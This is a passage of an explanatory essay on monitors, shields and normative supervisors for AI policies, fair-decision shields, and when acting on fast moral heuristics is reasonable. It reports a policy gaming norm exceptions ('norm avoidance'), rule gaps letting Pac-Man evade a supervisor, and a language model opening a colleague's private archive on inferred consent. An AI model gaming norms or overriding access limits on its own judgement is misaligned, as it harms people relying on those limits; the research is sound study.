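Cano and colleagues describe the loss as small in most cases, but that description fits their results for demographic parity much better than those for equal opportunity. Without a shield, the German Credit classifiers were right about 73% to 76% of the time. After a loss of more than 50%, their decisions would be less accurate than coin tosses. Relaxing the limit to 20 points roughly halved the loss. Some of the loss may be avoidable, because the researchers computed every shield as if the classifier accepted and rejected people equally often.

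Keeping to the limit in each period doesn't guarantee fairness over several periods. Suppose 10 people from group A and 90 from group B apply in the first year, and the shield accepts 10% of each group. In the second year, 90 from A and 10 from B apply, and it accepts 90% of each. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each year, but over both years the shield has accepted 82% of A and 18% of B.

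Cano and colleagues therefore tested shields over ten periods of 50 people, requiring the running total to be fair at the end of every period. A shield reused unchanged each period met the demographic parity limit in 95.7% of runs. Recomputing the shield each period from the totals so far succeeded in every run. A third version kept each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, but it stopped intervening when too few people from one group appeared. It succeeded in 83.1% of runs for demographic parity and 56.4% for equal opportunity.

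### What the count leaves out

Enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one would at least guarantee that the intended one holds. Limiting the count doesn't guarantee fairness, because an unfair process can stay within the limit. A fair process can also break the limit.

A lottery that accepts each person with probability one half, whatever their group, treats everyone alike. But with 50 applicants from each group, the acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 points in about 27% of runs, and a fairness shield would have to overrule the lottery in those runs. Chance also accounts for some of the 44% of cases in which unshielded classifiers broke the limit, so that figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers were biased.

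Conversely, a shield can meet the limit by treating similar people differently. It doesn't receive their qualifications, so it can't check whether two applicants are alike. Two identical applicants from A might get different decisions because one arrived tenth and the other last. The shield can also allow large differences before the final count, as long as it can still correct them.

The guarantee can also force strange decisions when one group is rare. Suppose the first 99 applicants all come from A. If the last comes from B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. To guarantee that the two groups' rates differ by at most 10 points, the shield must already have accepted at most 10% or at least 90% of A. Cano and colleagues expect such uneven sequences to be rare in most applications.

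Equal opportunity is also hard to enforce in practice, because the shield needs data afterwards on whether each person merited acceptance. Datasets contain this information, but a bank that rejects an applicant usually never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### Which parts of morality fit

Even with a perfect formal language, monitors are best suited to prohibitions on observable actions. A monitor can also enforce a duty to help if someone chooses a deadline and builds a fallback that can provide the help, though such a fallback is much harder to build than one that only has to brake. For equal treatment, a monitor can enforce a count, which may be useful to an employer whose regulator checks the same count every year. However, meeting the count doesn't establish that the employer treated any particular applicant fairly.

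Even with a perfect monitor, an AI system that acts on quick moral judgements could therefore avoid ever striking anyone and still neglect people, treat them unequally or act for bad reasons. Any assurance against those failures would have to come from the policy itself, which nobody has verified.

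## How have moral norms been built into monitors?

Researchers have built monitors that check a learned policy's actions against moral norms, mostly in small simulated worlds. These monitors resemble shields, which enforce specifications that a run either satisfies or violates, but moral norms have exceptions, conflict with one another, and create further duties when someone breaks them.

### Early designs

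Some of the groundwork comes from law. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into a computer program. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that the program was meant to determine whether the act applied to particular people. It didn't reason about obligations or look for the best course of action.

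Later designs put ethical reasoning into machines that act. Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2019) worked on robots that try to avoid ethical violations while planning. Also in 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to avoid eating ghosts while playing Pac-Man. They trained one policy to score points and another to follow the norm, and a further component chose between them at each move. The program ate about 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, but it did not output reasons for its choices.

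*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) keeps the norms outside the policy so that people can read and change them. The *normative supervisor* receives the current state and a list of available actions. It determines which actions comply with a written set of norms and passes only those to the policy, which picks the one it rates highest. It is therefore a kind of pre-shield. Unlike a classical shield, it reasons about the norms during operation, so engineers can change a norm without retraining the policy or computing a new shield.

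### From a norm to a list of permitted moves

The supervisor uses *defeasible deontic logic*. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right at one if it is safe. A program needs the prohibition, the permission that overrides it, and some definitions. One definition is that turning right counts as proceeding, without which the program couldn't tell that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. Another might be that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

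A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, then works out which obligations hold. It accepts an obligation if some rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

Neufeld and colleagues took their test case from the earlier Pac-Man work. When Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two power pellets, the two ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The norm of "vegan" Pac-Man forbids this. In the logic it becomes

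⇒ O(¬eat),

where O means "it is obligatory that", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ marks a rule that can have exceptions. But the policy has no action called "eat". It can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. Another rule makes the connection:

scared, in range to the north, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north).

Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 5). Moving north would take him to (2, 4), one step from the ghost, which might move into the same cell. The supervisor cautiously treats this possibility as a violation. The prover derives O(¬north), so the supervisor removes that move. The policy can choose any other move, including stopping, because none of them would leave Pac-Man within a step of the ghost.

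Neufeld and colleagues prove that this procedure returns either a set of compliant actions or nothing. It was also fast in the later tests of vegan Pac-Man, where the prover rarely handled more than 50 rules and took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

### Ghosts eaten under supervision

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts, running 1,000 games with each set of norms.

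| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by more than 97% and hardly changed how often Pac-Man won. His average score fell, but so did the highest possible score, from 2,170 to 1,370, because ghosts no longer earned points.

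The supervisor recorded the situation each time no compliant action was available. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in only two kinds of position under the vegan norm. In one, Pac-Man is in a dead end and a scared ghost is at the opening. In the other, he has two ways out and a ghost is near each. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost may move into his cell.

The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it lets Pac-Man walk into positions where he can no longer comply. A classical shield would block the earlier moves that lead to such positions. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a way to plan ahead would be desirable.

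They tried to prevent the problem by adding norms that keep Pac-Man away from power pellets, so the ghosts never become scared. He can win without the pellets, but he usually lost. The norms created more places where ghosts could trap him, and he would let a ghost kill him rather than eat a pellet. The policy also did not take the norms into account. When the supervisor blocked its highest-ranked move, the next-ranked move was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could wait there until a ghost arrived.

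A supervised Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor detecting it. In an early run of 100 games in which only blue ghosts were off limits, Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet together. The game made the ghost scared and then let Pac-Man eat it. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move complied with the norm as written. This is a failure of validation, because the rules didn't cover everything that can happen in the game.

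### Duties that begin with a violation

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that comes into force when someone breaks another duty. In a well-known example from the philosopher James Forrester, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently, even though that doesn't make the murder acceptable.

Such obligations are easy to confuse with exceptions. In an example from Hatschka and colleagues, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one anyway, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. This permission is an exception, so a seaside owner with a fence breaks no rule and can choose any colour. An inland owner with a white fence has done better than one with a green fence but has still broken the first rule.

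A classical shield can't make this distinction. Its specification for the inland cottage might be

G(¬fence) ∧ G(fence → white).

The second part of the specification adds nothing, because a run without a fence satisfies it automatically and a run with a fence violates the whole specification whatever the fence's colour. Once a violation is unavoidable, the system is outside the winning region and the shield has no safe action to allow. A δ-shield would still allow some actions, but if every action is certain to end in a violation, all of them have the same risk, so it allows them all.

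When the supervisor finds no compliant action, it switches to a separate procedure for choosing the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each available action is obligatory and counts how many norms that would satisfy and how many it would override. The score is

score = norms complied with − norms violated.

The action with the highest score goes to the policy. If several tie, the policy chooses among them.

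Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a recorded position with one scared ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another around the corner to the northwest. Going east, going west and stopping all violated the vegan norm. They then added a contrary-to-duty obligation, under which Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost. Moving in either direction now broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping but still recorded a violation.

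### Counting norms and ranking them

The score gives every norm equal weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose a hospital robot in a narrow corridor can either continue and knock over a patient, or stop. Continuing breaks the norm against knocking people over. Stopping breaks three norms, against blocking the corridor, delivering late and leaving a cart unattended. If these are the only norms that apply, continuing scores 3 − 1 = 2 and stopping scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the robot knocks the patient over. The result also depends on wording, because writing one norm as two rules doubles its influence.

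Hatschka and colleagues give each norm a level and a weight. Their program first minimises the total weight of the violations at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. For example, suppose a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child suddenly needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child has the higher level, so the parent breaks the promise. Weights add up within a level, so three small duties can together be as important as one large one.

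They applied the ranking to a Pac-Man who must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must pause after eating either. The first norm ranked highest. Over 1,000 games, he ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. Under the ordinary vegan norm, with no ranking, he ate 13 blue and 18 orange. The ranking mostly protected the blue ghost, as intended, but the permission to eat more orange ghosts also contributed to the difference.

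Hatschka and colleagues say that their program also led to fewer violations than the 2021 supervisor, but the evidence is weak. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with their program and 43 with the supervisor, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the norm that protected only blue ghosts, they compared their 1,000 games with an early run of 100 in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost under the supervisor. He ate none in the supervisor's later run of 1,000 games.

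With ranked norms, the hospital robot stops rather than knocking the patient over. But suppose the highest norm is never to touch anyone, and stopping would block a stretcher carrying someone who urgently needs surgery. The robot could make room for the stretcher if it brushed against a visitor's sleeve. It stops anyway, because every violation of a norm counts at that norm's level, however trivial, and no number of lower-level violations can outweigh a higher-level one. Designers could add an exception for light contact, but only if they thought of this case in advance.

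Norms can also guide a whole plan instead of a single move. Minimum-violation planning looks for the course of action that breaks the norms least. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), takes a similar approach with weighted norms written in temporal logic. Their method can steer the system around a trap before reaching it, but Neufeld notes that it requires a known model of the environment.

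### Punishing violations during training

Suppose a self-driving car plans a route along a private road that it isn't allowed to use. A supervisor stops it at the entrance, and it has to turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had learned the norm during training could have chosen another route from the start.

For this reason, Neufeld later used the theorem prover during training as well. The policy receives a penalty whenever it chooses an action that the prover classifies as forbidden, and it learns to predict future penalties separately from future rewards. The method combines the two predictions either in a weighted sum or by minimising penalties first and using rewards only to break ties.

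On a small 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, both combinations led to the same behaviour. The table shows the results over 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| With penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

In the smaller maze, supervision alone prevented every violation but made Pac-Man much worse at the game. Penalties alone improved his win rate but left many violations. Combining the two worked best, and the one ghost Pac-Man still ate was another power-pellet accident. In the larger maze, he ate about 34 ghosts per 1,000 games with penalties alone, 43 with the supervisor alone and 21 with both.

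Giving the norm strict priority also caused a problem in the larger maze. Pac-Man never left his starting position, because he couldn't eat a ghost there. Any move that might eventually lead to a violation was worse than standing still, however many points it might score. A delivery robot trained this way might never leave its depot. The weighted method avoided this problem, but it requires someone to choose the weight.

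Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles every policy's expected penalty and leaves their order unchanged. This is useful when the norm has strict priority. With a weighted sum, a larger penalty has the same effect as a larger weight, so the designer still has to decide how much compliance is worth.

Penalties can also miss contrary-to-duty obligations. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market. He must not enter areas where bandits attack, but if they attack him, he must negotiate by giving up his goods. He can't avoid the first dangerous area on this map. After training with penalties, he took the correct route but fought the bandits instead of negotiating. Being in the area was already a violation, so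 he received the same penalty whether he fought or negotiated, and fighting let him keep his goods.

Neufeld's solution is to count violations. The policy first minimises expected future penalties, then the number of norms broken now, and only then maximises reward. The merchant now negotiates by handing over his goods, because that breaks one norm and fighting breaks two.

Neufeld also proves that this policy minimises the expected number of steps on which a violation occurs, with earlier steps counting for more. However, a step that breaks five norms counts the same as a step that breaks one, so the policy would break five norms at once rather than one norm on each of two steps.

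Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld proposes counting the violations in advance for each combination of relevant facts and actions. The program can then look up the count, much as a shield does. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts another method from safe reinforcement learning to minimise penalties for violations. Its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that depend on time.

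### Advisors for Pinocchio

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design called π-NoCCHIO. The learned policy is Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a set of advisors replaces Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. The advisors, who may disagree with one another, represent stakeholders that might include the user, the manufacturer and the police.

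The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For a taxi, a passenger's urgent need for a hospital might override the ban on speeding, but an icy road might then restore it. The policy learns from the resulting judgements. The arguments make the reasons for each judgement easier to inspect, but someone has to supply them all, along with the norms. Alcaraz therefore developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data.

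A policy can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz describes *norm avoidance*, in which a system games the norms instead of respecting their purpose. A taxi that may speed with a sick passenger on board might learn to look for sick passengers so that it can speed. The thesis defines norm avoidance and gives a way to reduce it.

An earlier Pac-Man experiment may show a related effect. Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely after he first broke the vegan norm. He broke it in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the ordinary norm. They suggest that the extra rewards taught him to get into positions where a violation was unavoidable. But the permission itself explains most of the increase in ghosts eaten, and the number of first violations is too close to the result under the ordinary norm to establish that he learned this.

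Alcaraz tested each part of the design in experiments, including simulated taxi tasks for the policy and its advisors, but left formal guarantees for future work.

### Who supplies the norms?

Most work on ethical reinforcement learning doesn't use a monitor. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found 605 candidate papers published before January 2024. They give both 62 and 48 as the number they kept. In their classification, 22 papers changed the reward, 8 changed the policy, and one changed the set of available actions. Only six contained a mathematical proof.

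The review also found that research teams rarely used the same test environments and usually compared their systems with ones that ignored ethics. This makes it hard to tell which approach works best. Most papers did not state which ethical theory they followed, so the reviewers often had to infer it. They classed 13 papers as relying on the values of human experts.

In the Pac-Man and merchant experiments, the researchers chose the norms themselves, just as the designer of a fairness shield chooses its limit. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to make such decisions but don't answer, and their proofs start from norms that someone has already written down.

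Neufeld's small-grid version of the game shows how much depends on this step. Pac-Man's only duty in it is to be benevolent. One definition makes eating a person non-benevolent, and another makes eating the blue ghost count as eating a person. Neufeld added a matching definition for the orange ghost in the larger maze. Without it, Pac-Man could have eaten every orange ghost and the theorem prover would have detected no violation.

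## When is it reasonable to act on a fast moral heuristic?

In the Pac-Man experiments, somebody wrote down each norm before the game began. People rarely work from such a list. They make many moral judgments within moments, sometimes without being able to give good reasons for them. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about when it is reasonable to act on these judgments.

Suppose a clinic receptionist never gives out patients' details by phone. A caller says he is an emergency doctor treating one of the clinic's patients, who is unconscious, and asks what she is allergic to. The receptionist can refuse at once, as usual, or stop to consider whether this call is different. Stopping uses time the patient may not have, and the caller may be lying.

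### Rules that somebody has thought through

One reason to act quickly on a rule is that someone has already thought it through carefully. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished everyday principles from the critical thinking that selects them. The clinic's managers can take time beforehand to discuss who might call, how often callers lie and what harm a disclosure could do. The receptionist then doesn't have to repeat their reasoning during the call.

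People can also reflect after they react. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) notes that moral rules may stem from automatic emotional responses but that people maintain them deliberately. The speed of a judgement therefore doesn't show that nobody has thought about it.

Prior endorsement of a rule supports its use mainly in the kinds of cases people considered. If the managers discussed journalists and relatives but never emergency doctors, their approval of the rule is weak evidence that it suits a call from one.

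### Useful rules in the wrong place

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that moral heuristics produce real moral errors. He uses a definition from psychology, that people using a heuristic replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, law students who can't work out a difficult constitutional question may ask instead what a famous judge would think. The receptionist's hard question is whether telling the caller would wrong the patient, and her easier one is whether the caller is asking for a patient's details.

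Moral heuristics mostly work because they generalise from problems they suit. They fail when people apply them where the reason for the rule is absent. The clinic keeps details private to protect its patients, but withholding a patient's allergy from a real emergency doctor could kill that patient. So on Sunstein's account, it is reasonable to act fast when the case resembles those that made the rule a good one.

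Moral errors are harder to prove than factual ones. In one experiment, people estimated that a few pages of a novel would contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. That is impossible, since every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. No such proof settles a moral dispute. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare, can call their opponents' principles heuristics that usually promote welfare. Their opponents can reply that utilitarianism is also a heuristic that usually agrees with morality but sometimes goes badly wrong.

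In a comment on Sunstein, Barbara Fried asks how anyone can decide whether an intuition is a shortcut to some moral principle or a principle in its own right. If privacy matters only because disclosures harm patients, refusing to disclose information is a mistake when it protects nobody. But it may not be a mistake if patients have a right to privacy whatever the consequences.

Sunstein (2005) answers that people can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. The allergy case supports him, because people with very different moral theories would probably agree that the unconscious patient would want the doctor to know. But this method depends on agreement, so it becomes less useful the more people dispute a heuristic.

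### When more thinking makes a decision worse

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is one of Sunstein's critics, and Sunstein answers his work in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2005). In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), Gigerenzer defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores part of the available information and doesn't try to calculate the best option. Working this way sometimes makes a heuristic more accurate, so he rejects the common view that heuristics save effort by giving up some accuracy.

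His clearest evidence comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method for calculating the best mix of assets, but he divided his own retirement money equally among his options. Researchers comparing the two approaches found that equal division did better on several financial measures, even though the calculation used ten years of market data. With 50 assets, the calculation would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal division. Equal division requires no estimates, so it avoids the estimation errors that affect the calculation.

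Gigerenzer distinguishes small worlds, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, from large worlds, where they don't. Careful calculation finds the best action in a small world, but most moral decisions take place in large ones. He also rejects the advice to get as close to full calculation as possible. According to a theorem from economics, when people can't meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may not help. If the receptionist estimates the medical danger precisely but has no idea how often callers lie, she might make a worse decision than if she had followed the rule.

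Whether she should judge each call depends on how many of the callers are real doctors. Suppose she can tell real doctors from liars 90% of the time, and 5 of every 100 callers with this story are real doctors. If she judges every call, she will on average help 4.5 doctors and inform 9.5 liars per 100 calls. This is better than refusing everyone only if failing a doctor is more than about twice as bad as informing a liar. If only one caller in 1,000 is a real doctor, failing a doctor has to be more than about 111 times as bad.

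Gigerenzer, then, justifies a quick rule by its fit with its surroundings. Even a rule that sounds fair can fit badly. His example is parents who divide their time equally among their children every day. Suppose the children are born three years apart and each leaves home at 18. If there are two children, both receive the same total time. If there are three, the eldest and the youngest each get the equivalent of 8.5 years of undivided attention, but the middle child gets only 7.

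Another of Gigerenzer's examples is the heuristic of doing what an authority requests. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. In a partial replication in 2006, 70% were willing to go on past 150 volts, as were 63% of those who had watched another person refuse. Gigerenzer notes that a white coat can be enough to trigger the response. A caller who sounds like a doctor might trigger it too, which would leave the receptionist with two quick rules that give opposite answers.

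Gigerenzer says he isn't offering a theory of what people's moral goals should be. This limits how far the investment result applies to moral heuristics. Investors can compare strategies by their returns, but the clinic can't judge how well a rule has worked until it decides how to weigh privacy against medical need.

### Familiar problems and trained intuitions

*Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2014) bases its answer on where people's quick responses come from. In an interview with Edge, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient and work well for ordinary pictures. The manual mode is slow and easy to misuse, but it can handle new kinds of problems.

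Greene holds that the information behind a fast response can come only from genes, culture or personal experience. If none of these has prepared people for a problem, he argues, it would be a "cognitive miracle" for their instincts about it to be reliable. They should therefore rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. The receptionist, for example, has answered thousands of calls from relatives but perhaps none from an emergency doctor.

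It is hard to know which problems are unfamiliar. Greene's test is whether people's experience was adequate, and a problem can feel familiar even when it wasn't. Someone who grew up among people who cheated foreigners has plenty of experience with foreigners, and may cheat them without hesitation. He could recognise that this experience was bad training only if he already knew that cheating them was wrong.

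Greene treats disagreement as a warning sign. If two people agree on the facts but have conflicting intuitions about what to do, at least one of them has an unreliable intuition, and unless they can tell which, both should be suspicious of their own. This doesn't help detect errors that everyone shares. Dale (2020) criticises the notion of unfamiliarity itself in *Neurons and normativity*.

More controversially, Greene also argues that automatic responses produce *deontological* judgements, which rest on duties and prohibitions, while conscious reasoning produces *consequentialist* ones, which rest on outcomes. If so, people facing unfamiliar problems should favour consequentialist judgements. Much of the argument concerns dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. Greene claims that deontological judgements about these cases depend strongly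 on whether the person must use physical force on the victim, a factor he considers morally irrelevant.

In 2008, Greene and colleagues tested whether utilitarian judgements, which accept a harm for a greater total benefit, depend on conscious reasoning. They used *cognitive load*, a second task that occupies people's attention while they decide. If only utilitarian judgements need conscious reasoning, load should interfere only with those judgements, and the researchers reported that it did.

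The theory behind the experiment is disputed. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected it on empirical grounds. Even if the theory is right, load experiments can show only which judgements take effort, not which are correct. People can also reason hard to excuse something they already want to do.

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, disagrees that intuitions are fixed, automatic responses. He cites neuroscience research that describes the affective system, which produces emotions and quick evaluations, as a flexible learning system. An intuition could then be a trained skill. A receptionist with twenty years of experience may notice that something is wrong in a caller's manner before she can explain it, and her experience would be a reason to act on that intuition.

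The quality of an intuition then depends on what trained it. The receptionist will probably hear a complaint if she turns away a real doctor, but she may never find out if she informs a liar. Her experience could therefore gradually make her too trusting. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning mechanisms produce moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers who appeal to these intuitions must still give reasons to trust them. Greene has since suggested that some intuitions people experience as the voice of duty may only reflect the limits of this kind of learning. He agrees with Railton that progress requires a better understanding of the mechanisms.

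### Calculating when to think longer

Lack of time is also a reason to act fast because it increases the downside of deliberating, though it doesn't make the quick answer any more likely to be right. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems take this downside into account.

According to contractualism, people with different values should act on the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Real negotiations are slow and often impossible, so Levine and colleagues propose approximations that take less effort. An AI system could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply an existing rule. They treat a rule as the stored result of an earlier agreement, which the system can reconsider when circumstances change. For instance, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m.,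 but if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the reason for the ban doesn't apply that night.

The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N) − cost of the method.

Each gain is measured against what happens without an agreement, and the cost includes computation and the effort of gathering information.

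In one of their test cases, a stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to replace one flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The stranger wants an answer today, but the neighbour is away and can't be reached. Under a rule against interfering with other people's property, Hank should refuse. In a simulated negotiation, the neighbour would probably agree in return for a share of the money.

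Suppose applying the rule takes 1 unit of effort and leads to no gain, for a value of −1. Simulating the negotiation takes 4 units. If the simulation finds an agreement that gives each man a gain of 5, the product of their gains is 25. If the probability of finding one is p, the simulation has an expected value of 25p − 4, so it is worth running when p is above 12%. For the flower, p is probably much higher. If the stranger instead offers ten cents for pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains, p is close to zero, and Hank should follow the rule.

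The formula has a problem with units. If a third person also gains 5, the product rises to 125 and the threshold falls to 2.4%. If the same gains are written as 0.5 each, adding a person lowers the product. Designers would have to choose the scale carefully, because it affects how long the system spends on a decision. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise the idea.

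Their experiment didn't calculate it. They gave language models a simpler instruction: apply a rule if the case is standard or the stakes are low, and simulate a negotiation if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. This avoids a regress in which the system has to decide how long to deliberate, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. But the system will never deliberate about a standard case, even when the stakes are high, so it would never use the slower check on a rule that is wrong in a common kind of case.

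### What the language models did

Levine and colleagues tested four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, on 240 stories about AI agents. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would benefit one party slightly and seriously harm another. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. The researchers compared four prompts and measured effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, a model produced.

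| Prompt | Effort | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a yes or no answer | Very low | High on easy cases, lower on hard ones |
| Apply a rule | Low | High on easy cases, low on hard ones |
| Simulate a negotiation | Highest | Nearly perfect on both |
| Choose between rule and negotiation | In between | High on easy cases, better than the rule on hard ones |

When the models could choose, they mostly applied a rule in easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often in hard ones. This is good evidence that a short instruction can make a model vary its effort with the kind of case. The prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

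It is much weaker evidence that the extra effort led to morally better decisions. The researchers themselves decided that the correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. They also told the models simulating a negotiation to treat its result as the moral answer, and they marked the answers by the same standard. Nearly perfect accuracy therefore shows that the models could apply the standard, but not that the standard is right. Levine and colleagues call for tests with a wider range of moral trade-offs and more representative cases.

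In one hard case, an AI project assistant needs an old work email now in the private archive of a team member, Chloe. She is unreachable, and without the email the team may lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when prompted to apply a rule or answer immediately. With the other two prompts, it decided to open the archive because Chloe would benefit and would probably consent. The researchers marked the decision to open it as correct.

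But Chloe did not consent, and the model may be wrong about her. The instructions also told the model to assume that its decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That assumption removes an important reason for the rule, which lets colleagues rely on their archives staying private without wondering what an assistant might infer about their wishes. Colleagues lose that assurance if every assistant makes an exception whenever its simulation predicts consent.

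### Slow and fast AI

In a related design, a separate component decides when to think longer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) describes SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), which is inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. Fast solvers use only past experience, while slow solvers reason explicitly or search for a better solution. A *metacognitive* module monitors the solvers and chooses which to use, either at every decision or once for a whole sequence. It selects the solver that seems best suited to the problem, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether an action is safe.

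Researchers have mostly tested SOFAI on problems with clear goals. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), it found routes across a grid, with penalties for certain positions and moves. Using fast and slow solvers together produced routes more like the ones people take than using either kind alone. Resembling people is a reasonable aim for a model of human thinking, but it doesn't make a decision correct. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) applied the architecture to automated planning. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) used an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a model trained to reason at length as the slow one.

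*Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) explains how a system can train its fast solver on answers that its slow solver has produced or approved, so that it needs the slow one less often for recurring problems. If a system did this for moral decisions, its quick responses would be trained on judgments it had already endorsed, but they would also inherit any mistakes in its slow reasoning. A motion planner can check whether a path hits an obstacle before learning from it, but a system that learns from its own moral deliberation would need some other way to check whether the deliberation was right.

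## Does a verified fallback justify acting on fast moral heuristics?

Someone who wanted to let an AI system act on quick moral judgements, with a monitor and a fallback behind them, could argue as follows:

1. Designers can specify the gravest wrongs precisely.
2. The monitor detects a grave wrong while the system can still avoid it.
3. The fallback avoids it without committing another wrong that is just as serious.
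4. Any other mistakes the heuristic makes are tolerable or reversible.
5. Therefore the heuristic may act, even though nobody has verified it.

No author states the argument in this form. The premises and the unattributed objections are reconstructions. The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that acting on an unverified judgement is acceptable if something else prevents the serious mistakes. Hospitals rely on a similar assumption when they let a junior doctor prescribe drugs while a pharmacist checks for lethal doses.

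The closest published comparison comes from Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. In their design, a moral module reasons explicitly about which kinds of action are permissible. An opaque agent, such as a language model, then picks a specific action, and a Guard blocks it if it isn't of a permitted kind. They note that in some applications the Guard may amount to a shield that enforces moral constraints instead of safety constraints.

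Jahn and colleagues use an AI therapist as their running example. In one case, a patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself and asks the assistant not to intervene. The moral module finds a reason to report the risk and a reason to follow the patient's wish. Neither has priority, so the module permits either action and the opaque agent chooses. An unverified component therefore settles a serious moral question within limits that the Guard enforces. But Jahn and colleagues present the Guard as a way to enforce moral constraints, which is a weaker claim than that it makes the agent's quick choices acceptable. They have two proof-of-concept implementations and have not yet evaluated the full design.

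### Which part does deliberation play?

Deliberation doesn't meet Sha's requirements for a fallback when quick judgement is the primary controller. People often stop to think when a first reaction seems wrong, but deliberation is neither simple nor verified and may finish too late. Bubble sort is also slow, but it can serve as a fallback when the sorted list isn't needed urgently.

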